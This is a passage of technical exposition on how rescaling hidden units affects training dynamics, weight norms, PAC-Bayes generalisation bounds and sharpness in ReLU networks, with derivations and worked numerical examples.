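Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, $dw/dt=-\nabla\mathcal L(w)$, where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss. Take a hidden unit with incoming weights $a$ (including its bias) and outgoing weights $v$. Rescaling the unit does not change the loss, so $\mathcal L(ca,\,v/c)$ has the same value for every $c>0$. Its derivative at $c=1$ is therefore zero:

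$$a\cdot\nabla_a\mathcal L-v\cdot\nabla_v\mathcal L=0.$$

Under gradient flow, $\lVert a\rVert^2$ changes at the rate $-2\,a\cdot\nabla_a\mathcal L$ and $\lVert v\rVert^2$ at the rate $-2\,v\cdot\nabla_v\mathcal L$. These rates are equal, so the difference

$$D=\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2$$

stays constant throughout training. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every hidden unit of a network with ReLU, leaky ReLU or linear activations and any differentiable loss. Their proof also deals with the kink of the ReLU, where the ordinary gradient does not exist. Without biases, adding up $D$ over the units of a layer shows that the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of neighbouring layers is constant too.

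Only one rescaling of a unit gives the value of $D$ that training conserves. Rescaling the unit by $c$ turns $D$ into $c^2\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2/c^2$. If $a$ and $v$ are not zero, this increases continuously from $-\infty$ to $\infty$ as $c$ grows, so it equals the initial $D$ for exactly one $c$. The same is true in deeper networks, where the conserved differences are half the derivatives of the sum of squares with respect to the logarithms of the scaling factors. We have seen that this sum is convex. It is strictly convex if non-zero weights link every hidden unit, directly or through other units, to an input or an output. Its gradient is then different at every point, so no two rescalings give the same differences.

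We can also read off how large the norm will be. Write $P=\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$, which no rescaling changes. Then

$$\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2=\sqrt{D^2+4P^2}.$$

Rescaling a unit minimises its sum of squares when $D=0$, where the sum is $2P$. With $D=1$, the sum is 2.24 instead of 2 if $P=1$, and 20.02 instead of 20 if $P=10$. The first unit of the running example has $D=c^2-1/c^2$, which is about a million at $c=1000$. Gradient flow cannot reach such a large $D$ from a nearly balanced start.

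According to Du and colleagues, the usual random initialisations begin with small differences. This is roughly true of layers of similar width, but not of every layer. If each weight starts with a variance of one over the number of weights entering its unit, the incoming weights of every unit have a squared length of about 1. In a network with 4,000 units in each hidden layer and 10 outputs, the outgoing weights of a unit in the last hidden layer have a squared length of about $10/4000=0.0025$. The unit's sum of squares is then about ten times what balancing would give, and the unit ends up nearly balanced only if training raises $P$ well above 0.5.

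### Beyond single units

Other architectures have similar conservation laws, which largely correspond to their symmetries. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows that a block of two convolutional layers has one conserved difference per hidden channel, and that adding a shortcut around a block does not change the block's laws. For an attention layer with query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$, gradient flow conserves the whole matrix $W_Q^\top W_Q-W_K^\top W_K$.

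Gradient flow also conserves $W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ for two adjacent linear layers. If this matrix is zero at the start, then throughout training the two layers have the smallest sum of squared weights among all their equivalents, including those produced by shears and rotations. Gradient flow from such a start therefore never reaches the sheared pair of layers in the earlier example.

ReLU layers have no comparable protection against redundant units. Marcotte and colleagues recall from their earlier work that, for networks with one hidden layer whose units have different hyperplanes, all conservation laws are functions of the differences $D$. None of these laws limits $P$. In the running example with a cancelling pair, whose outgoing weights were $M$ and $-M$, we can balance all four units for any $M$. The sum of squares is then $4+4\sqrt2\,M$, or about 570 at $M=100$, although the same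 function can be represented with a sum of only 4. A balanced start therefore determines the choice among rescalings, but it does not guarantee a norm close to the smallest equivalent norm.

### Finite steps and noisy gradients

Real training takes steps of finite size. With learning rate $\eta$, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel as before, and each step changes $D$ by exactly

$$\eta^2\big(\lVert\nabla_a\mathcal L\rVert^2-\lVert\nabla_v\mathcal L\rVert^2\big).$$

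Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, derives the same formula for whole layers. In small networks, the total drift grew as a power of $\eta$, with an exponent between about 1.1 and 1.6. An exponent between 1 and 2 is expected, because the drift is proportional to $\eta^2$ over a fixed number of steps far from convergence, whereas in a run that converges, the sum of squared gradients is roughly proportional to $1/\eta$, so the drift is roughly proportional to $\eta$.

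This drift can bring a network closer to balance. Consider a unit with one incoming weight $u$ and one outgoing weight $w$, and a loss that depends only on $uw$, with derivative $g$. After one step,

$$u_{\text{new}}^2-w_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u^2-w^2).$$

If the gradient is computed on the full training set, $g$ goes to zero as the loss reaches its minimum, and some imbalance remains. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes gradients on random batches, and these usually keep fluctuating, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) finds that the imbalance goes to zero at a rate proportional to the variance of the gradient noise. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) calls this effect a "law of balance".

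When a unit has many weights, however, the noise balances the gradients rather than the weights. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves for a broad family of symmetries that SGD is drawn to a point where the gradient noise in the different groups of weights is in balance. This point does not depend on the initialisation, whereas the end point of plain gradient descent does. Suppose a unit has one outgoing weight $v$ and 100 inputs, with incoming weights $a$. Suppose also that the inputs vary equally in all directions and the prediction errors are unrelated to them. The gradient for $v$ depends only on the part of the input along $a$, which on average has a hundredth of the input's squared length. The average squared gradients are then equal when $\lVert a\rVert=10\,|v|$, and the sum of squares is $10.1P$ instead of $2P$. In this case SGD would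 make the norm independent of the initialisation, but the norm would depend on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the function.

The widely used optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight, does not obey the conservation law. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version in which every weight moves at the same speed in the direction that lowers the loss. For two linear layers, they found numerically that nothing is conserved unless each layer has a single weight, in which case $|u|-|w|$ stays constant instead of $u^2-w^2$.

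### Weight decay and balance

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ adds $-\lambda w$ to the gradient flow. This adds $-2\lambda\lVert a\rVert^2$ to the rate of change of $\lVert a\rVert^2$ and $-2\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$ to that of $\lVert v\rVert^2$, while the contributions of the loss still cancel. Hence

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-2\lambda D,\qquad D(t)=e^{-2\lambda t}D(0).$$

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) state in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* that, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, weight decay makes the initial imbalance between the norms of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights disappear exponentially, whatever the data. The same calculation applies to every hidden unit of a deeper network.

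With weight decay on all weights and biases, if the optimiser reaches a local minimum of the penalised loss, the sum of squares there is the smallest that rescaling can reach, whatever path the optimiser took. Rescaling leaves the training loss unchanged, so a slight rescaling cannot lower the sum of squares at such a minimum. Since the sum is convex in the logarithms of the scaling factors, no larger rescaling can lower it either. An exact cancelling pair cannot exist at such a minimum, because reducing $M$ would lower the penalty without changing the function.

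The imbalance $D$ can take a long time to shrink. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, it falls by a factor of $e\approx2.7$ every 10,000 steps, so reducing it from a million to 1 would take about 138,000 steps. After a short run, the norm can therefore still depend on the initial weights.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some support to the view that weight norms measure capacity. They trained 200 hidden ReLU units on four points of a function that two units can compute, starting from large random weights. The training error was lowest at epoch 447, when the units still pointed in many directions. Weight decay kept shrinking the units until about epoch 16,000, and by epoch 80,000 the remaining units pointed in roughly two directions. The test error fell long after the network had fitted the data. Within this run, then, a smaller norm went with a simpler function and better predictions.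 But the example is tiny, and weight decay changed the function as well as the norm.

### Training from an unbalanced start

If training always restored balance, rescaling a network before training it would not matter. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in their paper on Path-SGD, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers from Google Street View. The networks had two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. For the balanced start, they drew each unit's incoming weights at random with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of those weights.

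To create the unbalanced start, they took the same weights and picked a hidden unit at random 2,000 times. Each time, they multiplied the unit's incoming weights by $10c$ and divided its outgoing weights by $10c$, with a new $c$ drawn from a log-normal distribution. This changed about 1,800 of the 8,000 hidden units. Before training, the network computes the same function as it does with the balanced start.

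From the unbalanced start, SGD and AdaGrad, another common optimiser, did much worse. In many cases, both their training and test errors were too high to appear on the plots.

The reason is that gradient descent treats equivalent networks differently. Multiplying a weight by $c$ divides its gradient by $c$. To stay equivalent, the network would need a step $c$ times as large, but gradient descent takes one $c$ times smaller. For the outgoing weights the error goes the other way. The first unit of the running example, with a single input, computes $\tfrac1c\,\mathrm{relu}(cx)$. At $x=1$ it outputs 1 for every $c$. Suppose the loss has derivative 1 with respect to this output and the learning rate is 0.01. One step of gradient descent changes the output to

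$$\Big(c-\frac{0.01}{c}\Big)\Big(\frac1c-0.01\,c\Big),$$

which is 0.98 for $c=1$, 0 for $c=10$ and about $-99$ for $c=100$.

The experiment gives mixed evidence about norms. The unbalanced networks started with larger norms and made more errors on new data, so a norm would have correctly predicted that they would do worse. But they also failed on the training data, which suggests a problem with optimisation rather than excess capacity. The experiment also shows that ordinary training does not reliably correct an imbalance, even though it has no effect on the network's initial predictions.

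### An optimiser that respects rescaling

Path-SGD corrects the size of each step. It measures the change in the weights by the change in the vector of path products, and updates each weight as if the others were fixed. For a weight $w_e$ this gives

$$w_e\leftarrow w_e-\frac{\eta}{\gamma(e)}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_e},\qquad\gamma(e)=\Big(\sum_{\text{paths through }e}\ \prod_{e'\ne e}|w_{e'}|^p\Big)^{2/p},$$

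where each product runs over the other weights on the path.

If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, then $\gamma(e)$ falls by a factor of $c^2$ for each incoming weight, because every path through it also contains one of the unit's outgoing weights. The gradient falls by a factor of $c$, so the step grows by a factor of $c^2/c=c$, exactly as the weight did. The same argument holds for outgoing weights, with $1/c$ in place of $c$. In the single-unit example, Path-SGD turns $c$ into $0.99c$ and $1/c$ into $0.99/c$, so the new output is 0.98 for every $c$.

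Forward and backward passes like the one for the path norm compute all the factors $\gamma(e)$ at once. Neyshabur and colleagues estimate that this adds about as much computation as processing one more training example per batch, or 1% for their batches of 100. In the experiments, Path-SGD's curves from the balanced and unbalanced starts were identical. From the balanced start, Path-SGD often learned faster than the other two optimisers. Its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, although plain SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100.

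These identical curves weaken the claim that the norm is informative for trained networks. Path-SGD preserves the initial rescaling at every step, so the two trained networks still differ by the same factors as at initialisation. They make the same predictions, up to rounding, but have different weight norms, even though neither was rescaled after training.

### When the norm sets the learning rate

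In normalised networks, this kind of arbitrariness arises during ordinary training. If a normalisation layer cancels the scale of the weights $w$ before it, so that $\mathcal L(\alpha w)=\mathcal L(w)$ for every $\alpha>0$, the gradient is perpendicular to $w$, as it was to $v$ in weight normalisation. Each step of gradient descent without weight decay therefore lengthens the weights:

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2=\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(w_t)\rVert^2.$$

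The gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the norm, which gives the effective learning rate $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ described earlier. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, works out how fast the norm then increases. If $C$ is the length that the gradient would have at $\lVert w\rVert=1$, and we treat it as constant, the squared norm $R$ follows $dR/dt=\eta^2C^2/R$, which has the solution

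$$R(t)^2=R(0)^2+2\eta^2C^2t.$$

The norm eventually grows like $t^{1/4}$, so it doubles when training runs 16 times as long. The optimiser Muon replaces each gradient matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but singular values of 1. Its steps do not shrink as the weights grow, and the norm increases like $t^{1/2}$, doubling when training runs four times as long.

Li stresses that exact scale invariance is a strong idealisation. As a first check, the report averages the cosine between gradient and weights over 24 matrices of a small language model. In each of two runs, the average was within 0.0003 of zero, as the theory predicts, but the report gives it for only one point in training.

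Without weight decay, the norm of such weights depends mainly on the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of training. With weight decay, it settles at a level that depends on the ratio $\eta/\lambda$.

### Matched training schedules

We have already matched a run of gradient descent with weight decay to one with an exponentially growing learning rate and no weight decay. In *Position*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis prove a more general equivalence that includes momentum and makes the growth of the norm adjustable.

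Without momentum, the earlier derivation needs only one change. With $\rho=1-\eta\lambda$ as before, choose any $\alpha$ with $\rho\le\alpha<1$ and define $u_t=\alpha^{-t}w_t$ instead of $\rho^{-t}w_t$. The same substitution then gives

$$u_{t+1}=\frac\rho\alpha\,u_t-\eta\,\alpha^{-2t-1}\,\nabla\mathcal L(u_t).$$

This is again gradient descent with weight decay, but with the changing settings

$$\eta_t=\eta\,\alpha^{-2t-1},\qquad\lambda_t=\frac{1-\rho/\alpha}{\eta_t}.$$

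Setting $\alpha=\rho$ removes the weight decay and gives the earlier case. Values closer to 1 keep some weight decay and inflate the weights more slowly. For each choice of $\alpha$, the weights after $t$ steps are $\alpha^{-t}$ times as long as in the original run, and the predictions are the same. The theorem is exact for steps of any size, but it requires the loss to be exactly scale-invariant in all the trained weights.

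To meet this condition, Zhang and Louis used a fully connected network with normalisation after every hidden layer and froze the output layer, because its scale does matter. They trained the network on MNIST using SGD with momentum and varied the growth factor, both with and without weight decay. The test error stayed close to 10%. The path norm, with or without division by the margin, rose by many orders of magnitude. So did measures from PAC-Bayes bounds, which contain the squared length of the weights.

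The path norm rises here because the weights grow without any later weight shrinking to compensate, which increases the path products. Neuron-wise rescaling includes that compensation, so it leaves the path norm unchanged. For batch normalisation, Gonon and colleagues' method of treating the trained layer as fixed weights would largely avoid this rise, because the layer divides by a standard deviation that grows with the weights.

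Similar drift occurs with common settings, not only with an exponentially growing learning rate. *Position* also reports training a 50-layer ResNet on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, at a learning rate of 0.01. After the network classified every training image correctly, Adam continued to increase both the norm of the weights and their distance from initialisation. Under SGD with momentum, both stayed nearly level, and the test errors were similar for the two optimisers.

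Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the optimiser can influence which function training finds, and agree that a good measure should reflect such a change. They object only to measures that change a lot when the predictions and test error hardly change.

### Telling the function from the recipe

Norms are therefore most informative for comparing ReLU networks without normalisation that share an architecture, initialisation and training procedure, and that were trained with enough weight decay for the imbalances to fade. Each network's sum of squared weights is then close to the smallest that rescaling can reach, so a difference between two networks' sums reflects the functions they compute or the presence of redundant units. If the networks were trained with different optimisers, with different learning rates or for different lengths of time, the difference may reflect only those choices.

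We can check which of these explanations applies to rescaling by balancing the units after training, which requires no data, and measuring how far the sum of squares falls. A small fall means that little of the norm came from imbalance, while a large one means that the original value was misleading. We can also divide out the length of weights before a normalisation layer, since it doesn't affect the predictions. The defender's claim then no longer depends on which of the equivalent networks training selects, but it is now about the balanced norm rather than the norm of the trained weights.

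## PAC-Bayes bounds under rescaling

Every bound so far applies to a single weight vector. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random, usually from a distribution centred on the trained weights. They have given non-vacuous guarantees for networks with many more weights than training examples, which norm-based bounds rarely do. In their standard form they are as sensitive to rescaling as norm-based bounds, but their proof still holds if we choose the best rescaling after training.

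### A prior and a posterior over weights

A PAC-Bayes bound compares two probability distributions over the weight vector. We must fix the prior $P$ before seeing the training data. The posterior $Q$ may depend on the data in any way, and despite its name it does not have to follow from $P$ by Bayes' rule. To make a prediction, we draw $w$ from $Q$ and use $f_w$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

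$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\,\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)},$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the densities. It is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

David McAllester proved the best-known bound of this kind. In the slightly tightened form that *Bound to Disagree* (2026) gives, for losses between 0 and 1, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every posterior $Q$ satisfies

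$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\,\mathcal E(f_w)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\,\hat{\mathcal E}(f_w)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the average expected loss of the networks that $Q$ produces. The first term on the right is their average training loss, which we can estimate by sampling networks from $Q$. The square root is the complexity term, which grows with the divergence and shrinks as the number of examples $n$ increases.

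*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes the method as a generalisation of the union bound, the argument behind the bound for a finite list of $N$ candidates. If $P$ gives each candidate probability $1/N$ and $Q$ gives one candidate probability 1, the divergence is $\ln N$. Unlike $\ln N$, the divergence can be finite with infinitely many candidates.

The proof shows what we may choose after training. For any function $h$ of the weights,

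$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\,h(w)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\,e^{h(w)}.$$

This inequality, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, replaces an average over $Q$, which depends on the data, with an average over $P$, which does not. Take $h(w)=t\,(\mathcal E(f_w)-\hat{\mathcal E}(f_w))$ for some fixed $t>0$. For each $w$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of $e^{h(w)}$ over training samples to $e^{t^2/8n}$. Since $P$ does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds after averaging over $w\sim P$. By Markov's inequality, the average over $P$ exceeds $e^{t^2/8n}/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. If it does not, then for every $Q$ at once

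$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\big[\mathcal E(f_w)-\hat{\mathcal E}(f_w)\big]\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{t}+\frac{t}{8n}.$$

The best $t$ depends on the divergence, which we do not know in advance. The square-root form does not require choosing $t$, but it includes the extra term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$.

### How the weight norm returns

Nothing in this argument mentions a norm. It comes in with the usual choice of distributions. Let $P$ and $Q$ be Gaussians with means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ and the same standard deviation $s$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at $w$ is

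$$\frac{\lVert w-\mu_P\rVert^2-\lVert w-\mu_Q\rVert^2}{2s^2}.$$

Under $Q$, the first squared distance averages $\lVert\mu_Q-\mu_P\rVert^2+ds^2$ and the second averages $ds^2$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\lVert\mu_Q-\mu_P\rVert^2}{2s^2}.$$

*How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives the general formula for Gaussians with any covariances. If the prior is centred at zero and the posterior at the trained weights $w$, the divergence is $\lVert w\rVert^2/2s^2$. Centring the prior at the initial weights instead replaces $\lVert w\rVert^2$ with the squared distance from initialisation.

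For the running example, with $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(c,1)$ and $W_2=(1/c,\,1)$, the squared norm is $(c+1/c)^2$. The table uses $s=0.1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$.

| $c$ | KL divergence | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 5,100 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 500,100 | 2.24 |

Wider noise would lower the divergence, but it would also raise the average training loss. This trade-off explains how a PAC-Bayes proof can end in a product of layer norms. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* sets out the steps. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no output by as much as a quarter of the margin threshold $\theta$. Then a bound also holds for the trained network without noise: its probability of error is at most

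$$\hat p_\theta+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

where $\hat p_\theta$ is again the proportion of training examples with margin at most $\theta$. In a network with $L$ layers of width $h$ and inputs of norm at most $R$, we can again use a layer-wise rescaling to give every layer the same spectral norm $\beta$. The layers after a given one can magnify its noise by $\beta^{L-1}$, counting the earlier layers' effect on the signal as well, so the largest standard deviation that the proof allows is of order

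$$s\ \approx\ \frac{\theta}{R\,L\,\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)}}.$$

Substituting this into $\lVert w\rVert^2/2s^2$ gives a divergence of order

$$\frac{R^2L^2h\ln(Lh)}{\theta^2}\ \prod_{l=1}^L\lVert W_l\rVert_\sigma^2\ \sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_l\rVert_\sigma^2}.$$

The prior also has standard deviation $s$, so $s$ cannot depend on the trained value of $\beta$. The proof therefore covers a grid of possible values.

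### One hidden unit

The growth in the table mixes two effects, because noise of a fixed size does more damage at $c=100$ than at $c=1$. Rouchouse and colleagues separate them by rescaling the noise along with the weights. They use the network with one hidden unit from earlier, $f_w(x)=w_2\max(w_1x,0)$. The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the posterior adds noise to each weight with a standard deviation equal to the weight's own size. Now multiply every draw of the first weight by $\lambda$ and divide every draw of the second by $\lambda$. Each draw still computes the same function, so the random predictor and its losses are exactly as before. The formula for Gaussians gives

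$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\lambda^2w_1^2+w_2^2/\lambda^2}{\sigma^2}-1+\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{|w_1w_2|}.$$

The first term causes the $\lambda^2$ growth noted earlier. With $w_1=w_2=\sigma=1$, the divergence is 1 at $\lambda=1$, about 10,000 at $\lambda=100$ and about a million at $\lambda=1000$. With 50,000 examples, the complexity term rises from 0.011 to 0.32 and then 3.16.

The formula also contains the repair. The divergence is smallest at $\lambda^2=|w_2/w_1|$, where it equals

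$$\frac{2\,|w_1w_2|}{\sigma^2}-1+\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{|w_1w_2|}.$$

This depends on the weights only through $|w_1w_2|$, which no rescaling can change.

The divergence changes because we rescale the posterior but not the prior. Applying the same invertible transformation to both would leave it unchanged. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) obtains an invariant bound by assuming that the prior's centre is scaled in the same way as the trained weights. This assumption makes sense if someone rescales the whole training run, including the initial weights, but it does not help if they rescale only the final network, because the prior must not depend on that rescaling.

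### A chain of divergences

Rouchouse and colleagues compare two ways to remove the dependence on rescaling. One is to replace the weights by an invariant representation $\psi(w)$, and the other is to search for the best rescaling. For $\psi$ they use the vector of path products together with the signs of the weights, which determines the function of a ReLU network. Write $\psi Q$ for the distribution of $\psi(w)$ when $w\sim Q$, and $\lambda Q$ for the distribution of the rescaled weights. Then

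$$\mathrm{KL}(\psi Q\|\psi P)\ \le\ \inf_{\text{random }\lambda,\lambda'}\mathrm{KL}(\lambda Q\|\lambda'P)\ \le\ \inf_{\text{fixed }\lambda,\lambda'}\mathrm{KL}(\lambda Q\|\lambda'P)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

The first inequality follows from the data processing inequality, because applying the same map to samples from two distributions cannot increase their divergence. The map here is $\psi$, which rescaling does not change, so the left side is the same whichever rescalings we apply first. The second inequality holds because a fixed rescaling is a special case of a random one, whose factors may depend on the weights drawn. The third holds because we can always choose not to rescale.

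Random rescalings can reduce the KL divergence more than fixed ones. In the network with one hidden unit, let $Q$ draw weights from $P$ and then, with probability one half, multiply the first weight by 10 and divide the second by 10. $P$ and $Q$ produce the same functions with the same probabilities, and $\mathrm{KL}(\psi Q\|\psi P)=0$. A random rescaling can also bring the divergence to zero by undoing the random step in $Q$, but a fixed one can't turn the mixture $Q$ back into a single Gaussian, so it can't reach zero.

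All four divergences give valid bounds. For the first, we can repeat McAllester's proof with $\psi(w)$ in place of $w$. The function $h$ in that proof depends only on the losses of $f_w$, and $\psi(w)$ determines $f_w$, so every step still works. The other three divergences are at least as large as the first, so replacing it with any of them can only loosen the bound, which still holds.

We can choose $\lambda'$ after seeing the data, even though it acts on the prior. Rescaling both distributions by the inverse of $\lambda'$ does not change their divergence, so for fixed rescalings we can leave $P$ alone and rescale only $Q$. The theorem covers all posteriors at once, including the rescaled ones.

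This improvement relies on a property of the KL divergence that some alternatives lack. Rouchouse and colleagues also consider PAC-Bayes bounds that use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Mapping weights to path products and signs can increase this distance. For a single hidden unit, the distance between the weights $(3,3)$ and $(0,0)$, measured as the sum of absolute differences, rises from 6 to $9+1+1=11$ after the map. The bound also multiplies the distance by a Lipschitz constant, which the map can lower, so the bound can become either tighter or looser.

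### Computing the best rescaling

The first two divergences in the chain are intractable for realistic networks. The first has no usable formula because a path product of independent Gaussian weights is not Gaussian, and paths that share a weight have dependent products. Computing the second would require optimising over every way in which the random rescaling factors can depend on the weights. Rouchouse and colleagues leave open whether the best random rescaling attains the first divergence.

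The best fixed rescaling is much easier to find. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Take a hidden unit with $k$ incoming weights (including its bias) and $m$ outgoing weights, and let $S_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{out}}$ be the sums of their expected squares under $Q$. The expected square of a weight is its squared mean plus its variance. If we rescale the unit by $c$, the part of the divergence that depends on $c$ is

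$$\frac{c^2S_{\mathrm{in}}+S_{\mathrm{out}}/c^2}{2\sigma^2}-(k-m)\ln c.$$

The logarithm appears because rescaling stretches the posterior in $k$ directions and compresses it in $m$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation in $c^2$, with the positive solution

$$c^2=\frac{\sigma^2(k-m)+\sqrt{\sigma^4(k-m)^2+4S_{\mathrm{in}}S_{\mathrm{out}}}}{2S_{\mathrm{in}}}.$$

The algorithm rescales each unit in turn by this factor and repeats until the factors settle at 1. In a layered network, we can update all units in the odd-numbered layers at once, then all those in the even-numbered layers, because rescaling one unit does not change the factor for another unless they share a weight.

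When rescaling multiplies a weight with expected square $q$ by a factor $r$, the weight contributes $r^2q/2\sigma^2-\ln r$ to the divergence, apart from constants. This is a strictly convex function of $\ln r$ that goes to infinity in both directions. Two different rescalings always multiply at least one weight by different factors, so the sum over all weights is strictly convex in the logarithms of the units' factors and has exactly one minimum, which is the best rescaling. By a theorem on coordinate-wise minimisation, the updates converge to it from any starting point.

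A weight's contribution is smallest when the weight's expected square equals the prior's variance, so minimising the contribution can require a larger weight. The best rescaling for a PAC-Bayes bound can therefore differ from the one that minimises the sum of squares. The two agree when the network is balanced and the posterior's noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the prior in every coordinate. Then $S_{\mathrm{in}}-S_{\mathrm{out}}=\sigma^2(k-m)$ for every unit, so the formula gives $c=1$.

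### How much the bounds improved

Rouchouse and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks for MNIST and on one convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks had between 25,000 and 1.5 million parameters, 55,000 training images, and test accuracies between 95.8% and 98.1%. The CIFAR-10 network had about 5.2 million parameters, 50,000 training images, and a test accuracy of 86%. The best fixed rescaling typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter of its original value. Since the complexity term contains the square root of the divergence, this roughly halved the bounds, and some vacuous bounds dropped below 1.

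This improvement costs nothing in data or accuracy. The bounds nevertheless remain far above the test errors of 2% to 4% on MNIST, and much of the original divergence had little to do with weight norms. On MNIST, the prior had a standard deviation of 1 and the posterior one of 0.03. This mismatch alone adds

$$\tfrac12\Big(0.03^2-1+\ln\frac1{0.03^2}\Big)\approx3.0$$

to the divergence for every parameter. A weight would need to be about 2.5 in absolute value for its squared mean to add as much, which is far larger than typical trained weights. For the smallest network the mismatch contributes about 75,000, enough to make the complexity term 0.83. For the largest network the term is about 6.4, so halving it still leaves a vacuous bound.

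Rescaling can reduce this mismatch. Suppose a hidden unit has 784 inputs, a bias and 10 outgoing weights, and that its incoming and outgoing weights both have squared length 1. With the same prior and noise as in the MNIST experiments, the unit contributes about 2,390 to the divergence. The best rescaling multiplies the incoming weights, including the bias, by about 21. This widens the noise on those 785 weights and narrows it on the 10 outgoing ones, which lowers the contribution to about 407. It also raises the sum of the unit's squared weights from 2 to 454, although the unit was perfectly balanced before.

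A narrower prior would achieve much of this without any rescaling. With a standard deviation of 0.058 instead of 1, the same unit contributes about 530, and combining the best prior with the best rescaling lowers this to about 370. (We can try several priors if we divide $\delta$ among them, which adds only a small logarithm to the bound.) So part of the fourfold reduction on MNIST probably made up for a prior that was too wide. The CIFAR-10 experiment is more informative because it sampled the prior's standard deviation between 0.01 and 1 and the posterior's between 0.0001 and 0.05. The fairest test, though, would compare the best bound over all these settings with rescaling to the best bound without it.

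### A prior that scales with the weights

One can choose a prior that changes with the network instead of searching for the best rescaling. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) do this in *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*. They split the training data in two, train a network on the first part, and centre the prior on its weights $w^*$, with a standard deviation for each weight proportional to the weight's size. The bound uses only the second part, so the prior is independent of the data in the bound, as the theorem requires.

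The prior and the posterior are now distributions over relative changes in the weights. In the running example, raising the incoming weight $c$ by 1% raises the first unit's contribution to the output by 1%, whatever $c$ is. The same relative noise therefore has the same effect on every rescaled version of the network, and rescaling changes neither term of the bound. Kim and colleagues obtain the posterior by approximating the network by a linear function of the relative changes and fitting this function by Bayesian regression.

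The invariance holds for every transformation that multiplies each weight by a fixed non-zero number and preserves the function, including scaling the weights before a normalisation layer. The method has two drawbacks. Only the second part of the data counts towards $n$ in the complexity term, and weights that are exactly zero have to be left out because they would receive no noise.

### Sharpness

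Kim and colleagues point out that earlier work made measures of sharpness invariant to rescaling but left scale-dependent terms in the accompanying bounds. Sharpness describes how quickly the training loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum, and it corresponds to the part of a PAC-Bayes bound that measures training loss under weight noise. If we add noise of standard deviation $s$ to every weight at a minimum, the average training loss rises by about $\tfrac12s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Many researchers have proposed that flat minima, where $H$ is small, generalise better.

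Dinh and colleagues showed how rescaling changes this matrix. For a network with one hidden layer, multiply the first layer by $\alpha$ and divide the second by $\alpha$. The Hessian at the new weights is

$$H'=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-1}I&0\\0&\alpha I\end{pmatrix}H\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-1}I&0\\0&\alpha I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block for the first layer shrinks by $\alpha^2$ and the block for the second grows by $\alpha^2$. For example, fit $w_2\max(w_1x,0)$ to the single point $x=1$, $y=1$ with the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. At the minimum $w_1=c$, $w_2=1/c$, the Hessian is

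$$\begin{pmatrix}1/c^2&1\\1&c^2\end{pmatrix},$$

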